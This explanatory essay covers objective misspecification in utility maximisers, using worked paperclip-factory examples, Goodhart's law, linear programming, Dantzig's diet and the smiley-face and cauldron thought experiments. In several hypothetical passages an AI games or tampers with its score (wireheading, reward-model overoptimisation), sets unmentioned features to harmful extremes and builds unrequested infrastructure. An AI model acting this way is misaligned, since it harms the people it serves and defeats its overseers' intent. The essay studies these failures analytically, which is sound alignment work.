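# What a utility maximiser does with features its objective leaves out

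## Objectives, maximisers and the features they leave out

An objective is a rule by which a system ranks outcomes, usually a function that gives each outcome a number. A maximiser is a system that picks an option with the highest number from those available to it. Both ideas come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to work out what a capable machine would do with a given goal. A recurring difficulty is that any objective a person can write down refers to only a few features of the world, while the maximiser's choice determines many more.

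### The terms

Suppose a factory owner installs an automated system and asks it to make paperclips. The system needs an objective that a machine can compute, and the obvious choice is the number of paperclips made by the end of the day. A feature is one respect in which outcomes can differ, such as the number of paperclips, their colour, the thickness of the wire, how long the machines run, or whether anyone loses a finger. This objective depends directly only on the number of paperclips, so the rest are unmentioned features.

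The factory has only so much wire and so many hours, and the laws of nature apply to it as to everything else. The outcomes that the system can bring about within such limits make up its feasible set. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works with a simple formal version, which he takes from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A state of the world $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. It belongs to the feasible set $S$ if its cost $c(s)$ is no more than zero and no feature lies below its lowest possible value. A maximiser with objective $f$ then picks a member of

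$$\arg\max_{s \in S} f(s),$$

which is the set of feasible states where $f$ is highest. There may be several, if they tie.

Decision theorists call a function that scores outcomes in this way a utility function. Since acts rarely have certain results, they also need a way to score gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act $A$ as the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

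$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

Suppose the slow setting on the machine makes 5,000 paperclips for certain, while the fast setting makes 10,000 if the wire holds and none if it snaps. If the wire has a 60% chance of snapping, the fast setting has an expected score of 4,000, so a maximiser of expected paperclips chooses the slow one.

Under uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. The probability of rain is 60%. If the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. So someone who writes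 an objective for use under uncertainty can rank every outcome correctly and still get the wrong decision.

True utility is how good an outcome is, as judged by the people the system serves. For the factory, it presumably depends on sales, the workers' fingers, the neighbours' sleep and much else. A proxy is an objective that stands in for true utility, and a subset proxy depends on only some of the features that true utility depends on. The paperclip count is a subset proxy because it omits the workers' fingers. If nobody cares about a paperclip's colour, true utility doesn't depend on it, so omitting it does no harm.

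Neth explains the use of proxies mostly by the difficulty of measuring what people care about. For example, people care about education but measure test scores, or care about health but count steps. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes another obstacle, which would remain even if measurement were easy. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness has to define the word, and the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Defining happiness with other abstract words isn't enough, because those words would need definitions too.

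### The argument in three steps

With these terms the basic argument is short.

1. An objective names few features.
2. The system must still settle all of them. Every actual paperclip has some colour, and every production run lasts for some length of time.
3. A maximiser settles the unnamed features by their effect on the score.

If the owner doesn't ask for a colour, the paperclips come out grey when dyeing the wire takes an extra second per paperclip, but red if the supplier's red wire happens to feed through the machine faster. The highest-scoring plan also removes the guard on the cutting machine if it slows the line, unless accidents would stop the line for longer than the guard slows it. Either way, injuries to the workers' fingers count only through their effect on the number of paperclips.

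The first two steps are hard to dispute. The argument depends mainly on the third, which holds only to the extent that the system really is a maximiser. People also sometimes infer too much from this step. It implies only that whoever wrote the objective has given up control over the features it leaves out, and those features may still turn out well by luck. Stuart Russell's often-quoted remark that such variables will often go to extreme values is a stronger claim.

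### From Midas to the paperclip maximiser

The worry is much older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. Tales of genies and granted wishes often follow the same pattern.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the theme to automation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He remarked that many such tales assume that magic is literal-minded. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 without specifying its source and gets it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. In Wiener's industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity might go bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should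 have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

Wiener's often-quoted warning in this article applies to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in. He wrote that the users of such a machine need to be certain beforehand that the "purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. He was worried about a poor purpose combined with the loss of any chance to correct it. An owner who notices the bottles piling up in time still has that chance, because they can switch off the line.

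Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses paperclips to make two different points. It first gives making as many paperclips as possible as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, to show that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) need not have humanlike motives. Later it describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It is unsettled who thought of the example first. Eliezer Yudkowsky had mentioned a machine making infinite paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had in mind a machine that nobody had asked for paperclips, but whose goal had gone so far astray that tiny paperclip-shaped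 molecules happened to satisfy it best.

Bostrom's 2014 book made the example famous, and Frank Lantz turned it into a computer game, which Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* reviews. The book also gave the name "perverse instantiation" to cases where a machine satisfies a goal in a destructive way that the people who set the goal did not foresee. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile and that manipulates their facial muscles directly.

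These stories are often cited together, but they differ in what causes the harm. Midas's wish involves no maximiser, just a rule that applies to everything because it has no exception for food. One of the genies Wiener mentions, from the *Arabian Nights*, is malicious and has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him. The paperclip maximiser has no ill will. It searches a huge range of options for the one that produces the most paperclips, and the story gives it enough power to carry that option out. The stories illustrate the argument but are not evidence about how any actual machine behaves.

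### Four kinds of misspecification

Misspecification is any difference between a system's objective and true utility. One kind is a left-out feature, such as fingers, which the paperclip count omits.

An objective can also include the right features but give them the wrong weights. In Neth's example, the true utility is $\alpha x + \beta y$, but the designer does not know the weights and uses $x + y$. Suppose $x$ is the number of paperclips in thousands, $y$ is their strength on a ten-point scale, and the owner values a point of strength three times as much as a thousand paperclips. On the simple sum, a plan for 8,000 paperclips of strength 2 scores 10 and beats a plan for 4,000 of strength 5, which scores 9. With the owner's weights, the first plan scores 14 and the second 19.

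An objective can also be a stand-in measure that is merely correlated with the goal. The owner might track kilograms of wire used, because more wire usually means more paperclips. A maximiser of wire used has no reason to bend the wire into paperclips. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model, which learns to score answers, may come to score longer answers higher. Selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

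The last case is interference with the measurement itself. If the score is the number shown on the counter at the end of the line, a system can raise it without making any paperclips by waving a piece of metal in front of the counter's sensor. Researchers call the extreme form, in which a system manipulates its own reward signal, wireheading. This can happen even if the designer picked exactly the right features and weights, because the problem is in how the features are measured.

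What follows is mainly about omission, because designers can adjust weights and protect a counter, but nobody can list every way outcomes might differ. The kinds of faulty objective also overlap. A stand-in such as the amount of wire used can be seen as an extreme case of omission, since it depends on none of the features that anyone cares about.

### Goodhart's law

Outside AI, these problems are usually known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is broader and vaguer. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal,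 from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur, with long tails favouring the strong form.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures by mechanism. Their four variants are these.

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best.
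- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range and stops doing so outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Someone who chooses a site for windmills from wind-speed records, and then builds a great many there, slows the wind that the records described.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. In the supposed history behind the "cobra effect", British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

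In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) set out to map the ways of misspecifying a system's purpose onto these variants. The four kinds above fit only loosely, because they are differences between the objective and true utility that exist before any optimisation, whereas Goodhart's variants describe how such differences grow under optimisation.

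Manheim and Garrabrant classify omission as an "ignored additional cause", meaning that the goal depends on several factors and the metric relates to only some of them. If the ignored factor behaves like the error the designer assumed, it worsens the regressional effect. If it behaves differently, the failure is extremal, and the measure that worked in a normal factory fails in a very unusual one. Wrong weights are mostly extremal failures too, because they are a simplification that did well enough over the range where someone checked it. The answer-length example is causal. Tampering with the counter is causal if the person relying on the measure does it and adversarial if somebody else does, a distinction Manheim and Garrabrant make for a teacher who alters test scores. An AI system that tampers with its own score is an adversarial case, at least if one regards it as an agent separate from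 its designers.

### Maximisers on paper and in practice

All of this reasoning is about an idealised chooser. Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, concerns how people should decide, and it is often a poor predictor of their actual decisions. Wiener made a similar point about machines. In the game theory of his day, each player finds the best move against the best possible reply, and he thought this impossible in a game as complicated as checkers. Real game-playing programs gave numerical weights to things like pieces and mobility and played the move with the greatest weight. They maximised a rough score over the next play, which was far from the value of the whole game.

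A route planner that returns the shortest path on its map fits the definition closely, since it exactly maximises a very narrow objective. It is much less clear whether a trained language model fits, since after training it need not compute the reward that shaped it. Neth notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial, and sets the dispute aside.

A system can also count as a maximiser without containing an explicit utility function. Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms (for instance, that whoever prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ also prefers $a$ to $c$), then the agent chooses as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. As Neth points out, the theorems do not restrict which function this is, so satisfying the axioms does not guarantee good behaviour.

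Readers of *Superintelligence 12* argued in the comments about whether designers would build such systems. One objected that people satisfice (the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an answer that is good enough) rather than optimise, and that a sensibly designed mind would do the same instead of combining all its concerns into one function. Another replied that human minds are a messy product of natural selection, and that a designer starting afresh could give a machine a single utility function. Both were writing in 2014, with little evidence to draw on. But the argument about unmentioned features has some force even if the system is not a perfect maximiser. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy. On that view, a system that searches a little harder than its predecessor is somewhat more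 exposed to them.

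## How optimisation sets a feature the objective does not mention

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimises a function of $n$ variables when its objective depends on only $k$ of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

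Russell presumably used "unconstrained" to mean that the objective places no demand on these variables. They still have physical limits, and an extreme value is one at such a limit. The word "often" does not specify when the variables take extreme values, but a short derivation gives most of the answer.

### Spending the slack

Let $x$ be the amount of whatever the objective counts, and let $y$ be an unmentioned feature. Write $g(x,y)$ for the resources that a plan uses minus the resources available, so that a plan is affordable when $g$ is no more than zero. The system then solves

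$$\max_{x,\,y} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x,y) \le 0.$$

The score $f$ and the use of resources both rise with $x$. Suppose the best plan $(x^*, y^*)$ uses up everything available, so $g(x^*,y^*)=0$. Economists then say that the constraint binds.

Now suppose that some other value $y'$ would deliver the same $x^*$ more cheaply, so that $g(x^*,y')<0$. By switching to $y'$ the system would have a little of the resource left over. It could spend this slack on slightly more $x$ and get a higher score. But $(x^*,y^*)$ was supposed to be the best plan, so there can't be any such $y'$. It follows that

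$$y^* \in \arg\min_{y} g(x^*,y).$$

The unmentioned feature takes the value that uses the least of the shared resource. Neth likewise argues that if an unmentioned feature is above its minimum, the system can lower it and use the freed resource to raise a feature that the proxy includes. The argument holds whatever $y$ is, and whether or not anyone cares about it.

### A paperclip factory with numbers

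A factory owner gives an automated system 10,000 pence and asks for as many paperclips as possible. The system can choose a wire thickness $t$ between 0.4 and 1.2 mm. A clip costs $t^2$ pence, because the metal in a wire of a given length grows with the square of its thickness. Red coating adds 0.2 pence per clip. If $N$ is the number of clips, and $r$ is 1 for red clips and 0 for bare ones, the budget constraint is

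$$N(t^2 + 0.2r) - 10{,}000 \le 0.$$

The owner was picturing red clips made of 1 mm wire. Those cost 1.2 pence each, so the budget covers 8,333 of them. Bare clips at 0.4 mm cost 0.16 pence, and the budget covers 62,500. The maximiser makes the bare, thin ones. Here is how many clips the budget buys for several combinations:

| Wire thickness | Red clips | Bare clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mm | 27,777 | 62,500 |
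| 1.0 mm | 8,333 | 10,000 |
| 1.2 mm | 6,097 | 6,944 |

The coating's effect on output also depends on the wire's thickness. The coating reduces output by a sixth with 1 mm wire, but by more than half with 0.4 mm wire, because it is then the larger part of the cost. An owner who tested the system on thick wire would therefore underestimate the pressure to drop the coating once the wire is thinner.

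The result also depends on the budget running out. If the machine can only bend 5,000 clips a day, a full day's output of even the thickest red clips costs just 8,200 pence, so money is left over whatever the system does. Every combination in the table then gives the same score. Machine time now limits output, so the system instead optimises features that affect how fast the machine runs.

### Ties, limits and middle values

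A slightly more general way to look at this is to ask what score the system could reach if somebody fixed the unmentioned feature by hand. Call this

$$F(y) = \max_x \{ f(x) : g(x,y) \le 0 \}.$$

A maximiser free to choose $y$ picks whichever value makes $F$ highest. Coupling means $F$ varies with $y$, either because they share a resource or because one affects the other. $F$ can have three main shapes.

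**No coupling.** Suppose the factory has blue and green labels for its boxes, which cost the same and take the same time to stick on. $F$ is then flat, so the colours tie. Osborne notes in *Mathematical methods for economic theory* that an optimisation problem can have many maximisers, though it has at most one maximum value. The objective doesn't determine which label to use, so the choice depends on details of the program. A program that tries the colours in alphabetical order will choose blue if it keeps the first best option, and green if it replaces its current choice whenever a new option does at least as well. Others might keep last week's setting or pick at random. Optimisation doesn't push the colour towards an extreme, although the owner could still be unlucky if the program picks green and customers take that to mean the clips are rustproof.

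**A shared resource.** Thicker wire uses up money that could buy more clips. For bare clips, $F(t) = 10{,}000/t^2$ keeps rising as the wire gets thinner, so the maximiser sets thickness to its lower limit. Neth's example with happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ works the same way. The feasible states satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither feature below zero. If the two matter equally, the best feasible state has about 3.32 of each. A system that maximises happiness alone chooses about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem about incomplete objectives for a model in which every feature uses up resources and so competes with the others in this way.

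**Cause and effect, with the best value in the middle.** Let $v$ be the speed of the production line in thousands of clips per hour, from 0 to 10, and suppose that a fraction $v/10$ of the clips jam. Output is then

$$v\left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right).$$

Its slope is $1 - v/5$, which is zero at $v = 5$, halfway between the slowest and the fastest speed. At that speed the line makes 2,500 good clips an hour. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the general reason that the slope must be zero at such a point: if a system can move in either direction, any nonzero slope would mean that one direction is an improvement.

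A middle value isn't necessarily a good one. If workers can only keep up safely at a speed of 3, the maximiser still runs the line at 5, because a speed of 3 would produce only 2,100 clips. The best speed can also move to a limit when conditions change. If the motor can't go faster than 4, the maximiser runs it at 4. If an engineer halves the rate of jamming, the best speed doubles to 10, the top of the range. The speed had stayed moderate only because jams reduced the score.

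So Russell's "often" is a judgement about how the features people leave out are usually connected with the ones they name. It seems reasonable to me when the left-out features take money, time, energy or material, as safety guards and good-quality wire do.

 It is weaker for features that affect the score through a chain of causes, since those can settle anywhere.

### How small a link is enough

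Suppose a blue label adds 0.0001 pence to the cost of a clip and a green one adds nothing. With bare 0.4 mm wire, the budget covers 62,460 clips with blue labels and 62,500 with green. The maximiser chooses green every time, even though the difference is about 0.06% and an owner who liked blue would probably give up forty clips to have it.

This follows from the definition of a maximiser, which picks the highest-scoring option however small its lead. Osborne gives a short proof of a closely related fact, that applying any increasing function to an objective leaves the set of solutions unchanged. If the owner scored the system on the logarithm of the number of clips, the gap in score between the labels would shrink to less than a thousandth, but the labels would still be green.

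A maximiser chooses the act with the highest expected utility, however small the margin. Changing the gaps between utilities changed the decision in the umbrella example because the outcomes were uncertain, so the gaps affected the expected utility of each act.

A very small link may have no effect in practice, for two reasons. First, clips come in whole numbers. The 8,333 red clips at 1 mm cost 9,999.6 pence, and the remaining 0.4 pence won't buy another, so a label that adds less than that to the whole bill doesn't change the number of clips. Second, real systems have to estimate their scores. If output varies by a few per cent between trial runs, a system that learns from a handful of runs can't detect a difference of 0.06%, and chance will probably decide the colour. A system with a more accurate model of the factory would find more of these small links and have fewer ties to break.

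### Corners

The clearest mathematical support for Russell's remark comes from linear programming, a method for problems in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. The feasible set has flat sides and corners. *Adaptive Algorithms with Sharp Convergence Rates for Stochastic Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) restates the standard theorem from a textbook by Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis. If the feasible set has at least one corner, then either the cost can fall without limit or some corner is optimal. A linear score changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so moving one way along the line never makes the score worse. The system can keep going that way until it reaches a side, then follow that side to a corner.

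*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this theorem to argue that what Russell says happens "often" is certain to happen in linear problems. It adds that something similar tends to happen in other problems, because many of them resemble linear ones.

"Certain" is too strong, for two reasons. First, if the score is constant along a whole edge, the points in the middle score as well as the corners at its ends.

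Second, a corner of the feasible set can lie in the middle of a variable's range. Suppose a factory has ten hours of labour, and each thousand clips needs one hour of cutting and one hour of bending. If $y$ is the number of hours spent on cutting, then output $x$, in thousands, can't exceed $y$ or $10 - y$. The only optimal plan makes 5,000 clips with $y = 5$. This point is a corner of the feasible triangle, but $y$, which the objective doesn't mention, is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

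In a linear programming problem with $n$ variables, each with its own upper or lower limit, and $m$ other constraints, at least $n - m$ of the variables are at one of their limits at any corner. In the cutting and bending example, $n$ and $m$ are both 2, so that minimum is zero. When there are many more variables than other constraints, most of the variables must be at a limit.

The economist George Stigler's 1945 diet problem shows how strongly optimisation can set a feature the objective does not mention. Stigler wanted the cheapest diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements, using a list of 77 foods. Any diet at a corner of the feasible set must leave out at least 68 of them. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that Stigler's clever shortcut gave a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on the same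 problem to test the simplex method, which Dantzig had just invented for linear programmes. They found that the true minimum was $39.69.

Stigler knew that his objective left out palatability, variety and the prestige of different foods. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that professional dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive as his because they took these into account. He wrote of the cheapest diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". He also pointed out that spending slightly more would buy much more variety. A system that minimises cost will never make that trade, even though a person usually would.

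### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day. As the objective he chose the weight of the food minus the weight of its water, which he hoped would stop him feeling hungry. He entered data on more than 500 foods.

The first diet looked a little odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data gave vinegar a water content of zero, so the program counted all of it as filling. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four dissolved in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no upper limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

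Dantzig limited himself to three cubes a day. The program then prescribed two pounds of bran and, once he limited the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne then put him on her own diet, using some of the computer's results, and he lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar result came from a measurement error, which correct data would have fixed. The bouillon result came from an omission, since neither the objective nor the constraints limited salt. Salt went very high because it came with the dry weight that the objective rewarded, while wire thickness went low because thick wire costs money that could buy more clips. An unmentioned feature can therefore go to either end of its range, depending on which end improves the score.

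Dantzig understood linear programmes better than almost anyone alive and planned to follow the diet himself, but he still didn't think of salt until he saw the bouillon cubes.

Language models make similar omissions when they turn verbal descriptions of planning problems into optimisation models. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the errors, which include leaving out a cost. If a staffing model omits the cost of firing people, the solver treats layoffs as free and uses too many of them. Such errors are easy to miss because testers usually check only whether an optimisation model reaches the right optimal value. A model that omits a constraint can pass this test if the constraint does not bind in the test problem. For some of the language models examined, up to 31.1% of the outputs that reached the right value still had structural errors.

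### Does uncertainty make a maximiser cautious?

So far the example has assumed that the system knows exactly how its factory works. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post, quotes Russell's sentence and disagrees with it. The post argues that extreme values are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly. It says an intelligent system built to maximise paperclips would allow for unknown physics or hidden adversaries, so it would avoid irreversible steps and spend its early effort on learning.

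Uncertainty can move the best thickness away from its limit. Suppose the system assigns a 50% chance that 0.4 mm wire will snap and ruin the whole run, and no such risk to 0.5 mm wire. The thinner wire then has an expected output of 31,250 clips. The 0.5 mm wire costs 0.25 pence per clip and yields 40,000 clips for certain, so the system chooses it.

But uncertainty doesn't protect the coating, because bare clips carry no extra risk to production in this example, so the system still makes them. Uncertainty protects a feature only where an extreme value might hurt the score. The post acknowledges that this sort of caution probably wouldn't make human survival any more likely, since a machine might keep its options open just by storing human DNA.

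One commenter asked whether the value of information might itself lead to extremes, and another suggested that a system worried about distant dangers would want a sizeable share of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. The post's author replied that Russell's claim is probably true of classical optimisation, where a system can set the variables to any allowed values, but that a real agent can't return from some states once it has entered them. This irreversibility is a good reason to expect a capable system to delay some choices, but a much weaker reason to expect it to keep variables at moderate values once it has learned what it needs to know.

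### Edge instantiation

A value at the limit of its range can look ordinary, as thin, bare wire does in many paperclips. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky uses the title term for cases where the highest-scoring outcome is so extreme that people would hardly recognise it as what they asked for. He hypothesises that this would be a persistent problem for advanced AI systems.

Yudkowsky's main example is giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which is his summary of a broader proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that simple machines could first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

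The simplified version still shows the mechanism. Suppose the objective is the number of smiling faces, and anything of the right shape counts. The objective doesn't mention size, but each face uses matter. Halving the width of a solid face while keeping its shape reduces its volume to an eighth, so the same matter makes eight times as many faces. Size plays the same part here as wire thickness did in the factory. Maximising the number of faces therefore makes each one as small as it can be while still counting, and Yudkowsky predicts a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces.

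Yudkowsky argues that a maximiser systematically pushes features the objective leaves out towards the edge of what the instruction allows, and that clearer wording may only move the edge. The instruction is ambiguous, since "smiling face" covers many sizes, as "paperclip" covers every thickness from 0.4 to 1.2 mm. But if ambiguity were the whole problem, the system would often settle on something fairly ordinary. A thickness drawn evenly at random from that range would fall within 0.01 mm of the lower limit about one time in eighty, whereas the maximiser chooses the lower limit every time. If the owner rules out wire thinner than 0.8 mm, the clips will be exactly 0.8 mm thick.

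How strange the result looks depends on what the system can do. If a new machine could draw wire down to 0.2 mm, each bare clip would cost 0.04 pence and the budget would cover 250,000 of them. The objective would stay the same, but the best feasible clip would be flimsier. Similarly, a weak system might be able to produce smiles only by pleasing people, and would seem to work as intended until it gained other ways to produce them.

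In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. He argued that tiny pictures of smiley faces would not fool such a recogniser.

Yudkowsky gave Hibbard two answers in *Magical Categories*. First, a vast number of concepts fit any set of training pictures, so if none of the pictures shows a molecular smiley face, the pictures alone don't determine whether one counts as a smile. Second, even with a perfect recogniser, a powerful machine could wire real human faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce them.

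The second answer is more useful here because it doesn't rely on the recogniser making a mistake. An accurate recogniser fixes the size of the faces and leaves other features free, including whether a happy person is behind the smile. It is less clear that this answer defeats what Hibbard actually proposed. He wanted machines to use voices and body language as well as faces, and by 2004 he wanted people's agreement to continually update the machine's concept of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a machine would then mass-produce whatever it classed as expressions of agreement, in the form easiest to make. That reply assumes a machine that maximises a quantity of approval, but Hibbard had warned in 2001 against reducing a machine's values to a single number. His example was average human happiness, which a machine might raise by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

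## Goals that do not say how much, how long or how certain

People often give instructions without saying how much to make, how long to go on or how sure to be of success. Someone who asks a colleague to fill the kettle, for example, doesn't add a deadline or a confidence level. Unlike a paperclip's colour or wire thickness, these are features of the outcome as a whole, but a maximiser settles them in the same way as thickness, by their effect on the score.

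### Three ways to ask for paperclips

Suppose first that the score is the number of clips ever made. The system then never finishes, and it also has no reason to start soon. Imagine the factory can double its capacity by stopping production for a year to build machines. It loses that year's output but doubles the output of every later year, which raises the total if the factory runs for long enough. A year later, the same reasoning favours another pause. If the doubling could go on forever, there would be no best date for making the first clip. In a finite world, the system delays production until building more machines would no longer raise the total.

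Discounting changes this. It means counting a clip for less the later it is made, usually by multiplying its value by a fixed factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. A factory that makes $M$ clips a year forever, starting now, then scores

$$M + \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \dots = \frac{M}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the system spends a year building capacity and then makes $2M$ clips a year, it scores $2\gamma M/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the yearly discount factor. This is higher than the $M/(1-\gamma)$ it would score by making $M$ clips a year from the start only if $\gamma$ is more than a half. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the system keeps building as long as another year of it adds more than about 5.3% to its capacity, and then starts making clips.

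Discounting also keeps the totals finite. Without it, one clip a year forever and a million clips a year forever both add up to infinity, so the system can't rank them. But discounting gives the system no reason to stop making clips. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a clip made in a hundred years is worth about 0.6% of a clip made today, which is still more than zero. When that year comes, the system will value that year's clips in full.

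The goal "a million clips as soon as possible" limits the quantity and rewards speed. Suppose the factory's one machine makes 5,000 clips a day, so the job takes 200 days. The machine can also build copies of itself, but each copy takes 20 days, during which no clips are made. If the system builds one copy before making any clips, the whole job takes 120 days. With two copies it takes about 107 days and with three it takes 110, so the system builds two. Once the system is certain that it has made a million clips, all its options score equally under this goal, including running the empty machines all night.

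"A million clips in stock at noon" specifies a time as well as an amount. Finishing early adds nothing to the score, so the system hurries only to leave itself a margin. But the score now depends on stock, so the system may lock the loading bay all morning to stop customers from collecting clips. It also has no use for the machines after noon, so it will run them without oil and ruin the factory if doing so slightly improves the chance of reaching a million.

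None of the three instructions specifies how certain success should be. For a system that maximises expected score, a higher chance of success is better, however high the chance already is.

### Exactly one million

Giving the paperclip maximiser a fixed quantity to make may not render it harmless. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips still might not stop. It may always give some probability to having hallucinated the clips, or to having false memories of making them. It would then expect to do slightly better by continuing to act, and by building more infrastructure to act with, than by halting. This is over-verification, or endless further effort to make sure that a finished goal has been met.

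The word "exactly" makes the problem a little worse, because the machine can't make spares in case some clips are defective. If the goal were at least a million good clips, and one clip in a thousand were defective, about 1,200 spares would make a shortfall from defects extremely unlikely. But spares would do little to resolve the kind of doubt Bostrom describes, since a machine that might have hallucinated the first million clips might be hallucinating the spares too.

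Yudkowsky describes a similar case, based on the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a machine has to fill a cauldron. In the crudest version, the score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four and the machine floods the workplace. A rule against moving more than 50 kilograms of material doesn't help, because the machine can obey it and build other machines to do the carrying. So the designer tries a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise.

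Extra water now adds nothing to the score in itself, but a plan's expected score is its probability of success. Suppose the machine can raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody takes water out. Building the helpers adds 0.0009 to the expected score, and nothing in the objective counts against it, so the machine builds them.

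If each further round of precautions removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, the next round adds 0.00009, the one after that 0.000009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, although all the rounds after 99.9% can't add more than 0.001 between them. That makes the problem look easy to cure, since a small cost will outweigh the gains quite soon. Let $p(n)$ be the probability of success after $n$ rounds and let each round cost $c$. If the score is $p(n) - cn$, the machine does another round only while

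$$p(n+1) - p(n) > c.$$

A machine that is 99.9% certain does one more round and then stops if the penalty per round is 0.0005, but it stops at once if the penalty is 0.001.

The stopping point depends on how the penalty for effort compares with the value of the goal. If a full cauldron is worth 1,000 instead of 1 and the penalty stays at 0.0005, the machine does four more rounds instead of one. A harder problem is that the penalty, like the goal, covers only the features the designer thought to include. If it penalises each bucket carried, the machine can use a hose without penalty. If it penalises the machine's own use of electricity, the machine has a reason to run the helpers from the neighbours' supply.

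Some programs would stop seeking more certainty by accident. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish $1 - 10^{-17}$ from 1, so once the probability of success reached about sixteen nines, the plans would score the same. Relying on this would be unwise, because a program that stores the probability of failure instead can track far smaller differences.

### The quart of milk

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) challenges the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to do things such as gather resources and improve themselves. He imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gallow argues that it would be irrational for this agent to do such things first, because they would delay the milk.

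Gallow is right about the milk, but the paperclip example shows that his conclusion depends heavily on the length of the job. A system that has to make a million clips as soon as possible will build more machines first, because 40 days of building shortens production by more than 130 days. A trip to the shop is too short for that sort of preparation to save time, but the agent could still save time by driving through red lights, which takes no preparation. Gallow needs only the narrower point that some goals give an agent no reason to seek resources, and he isn't proposing the errand as a safe design.

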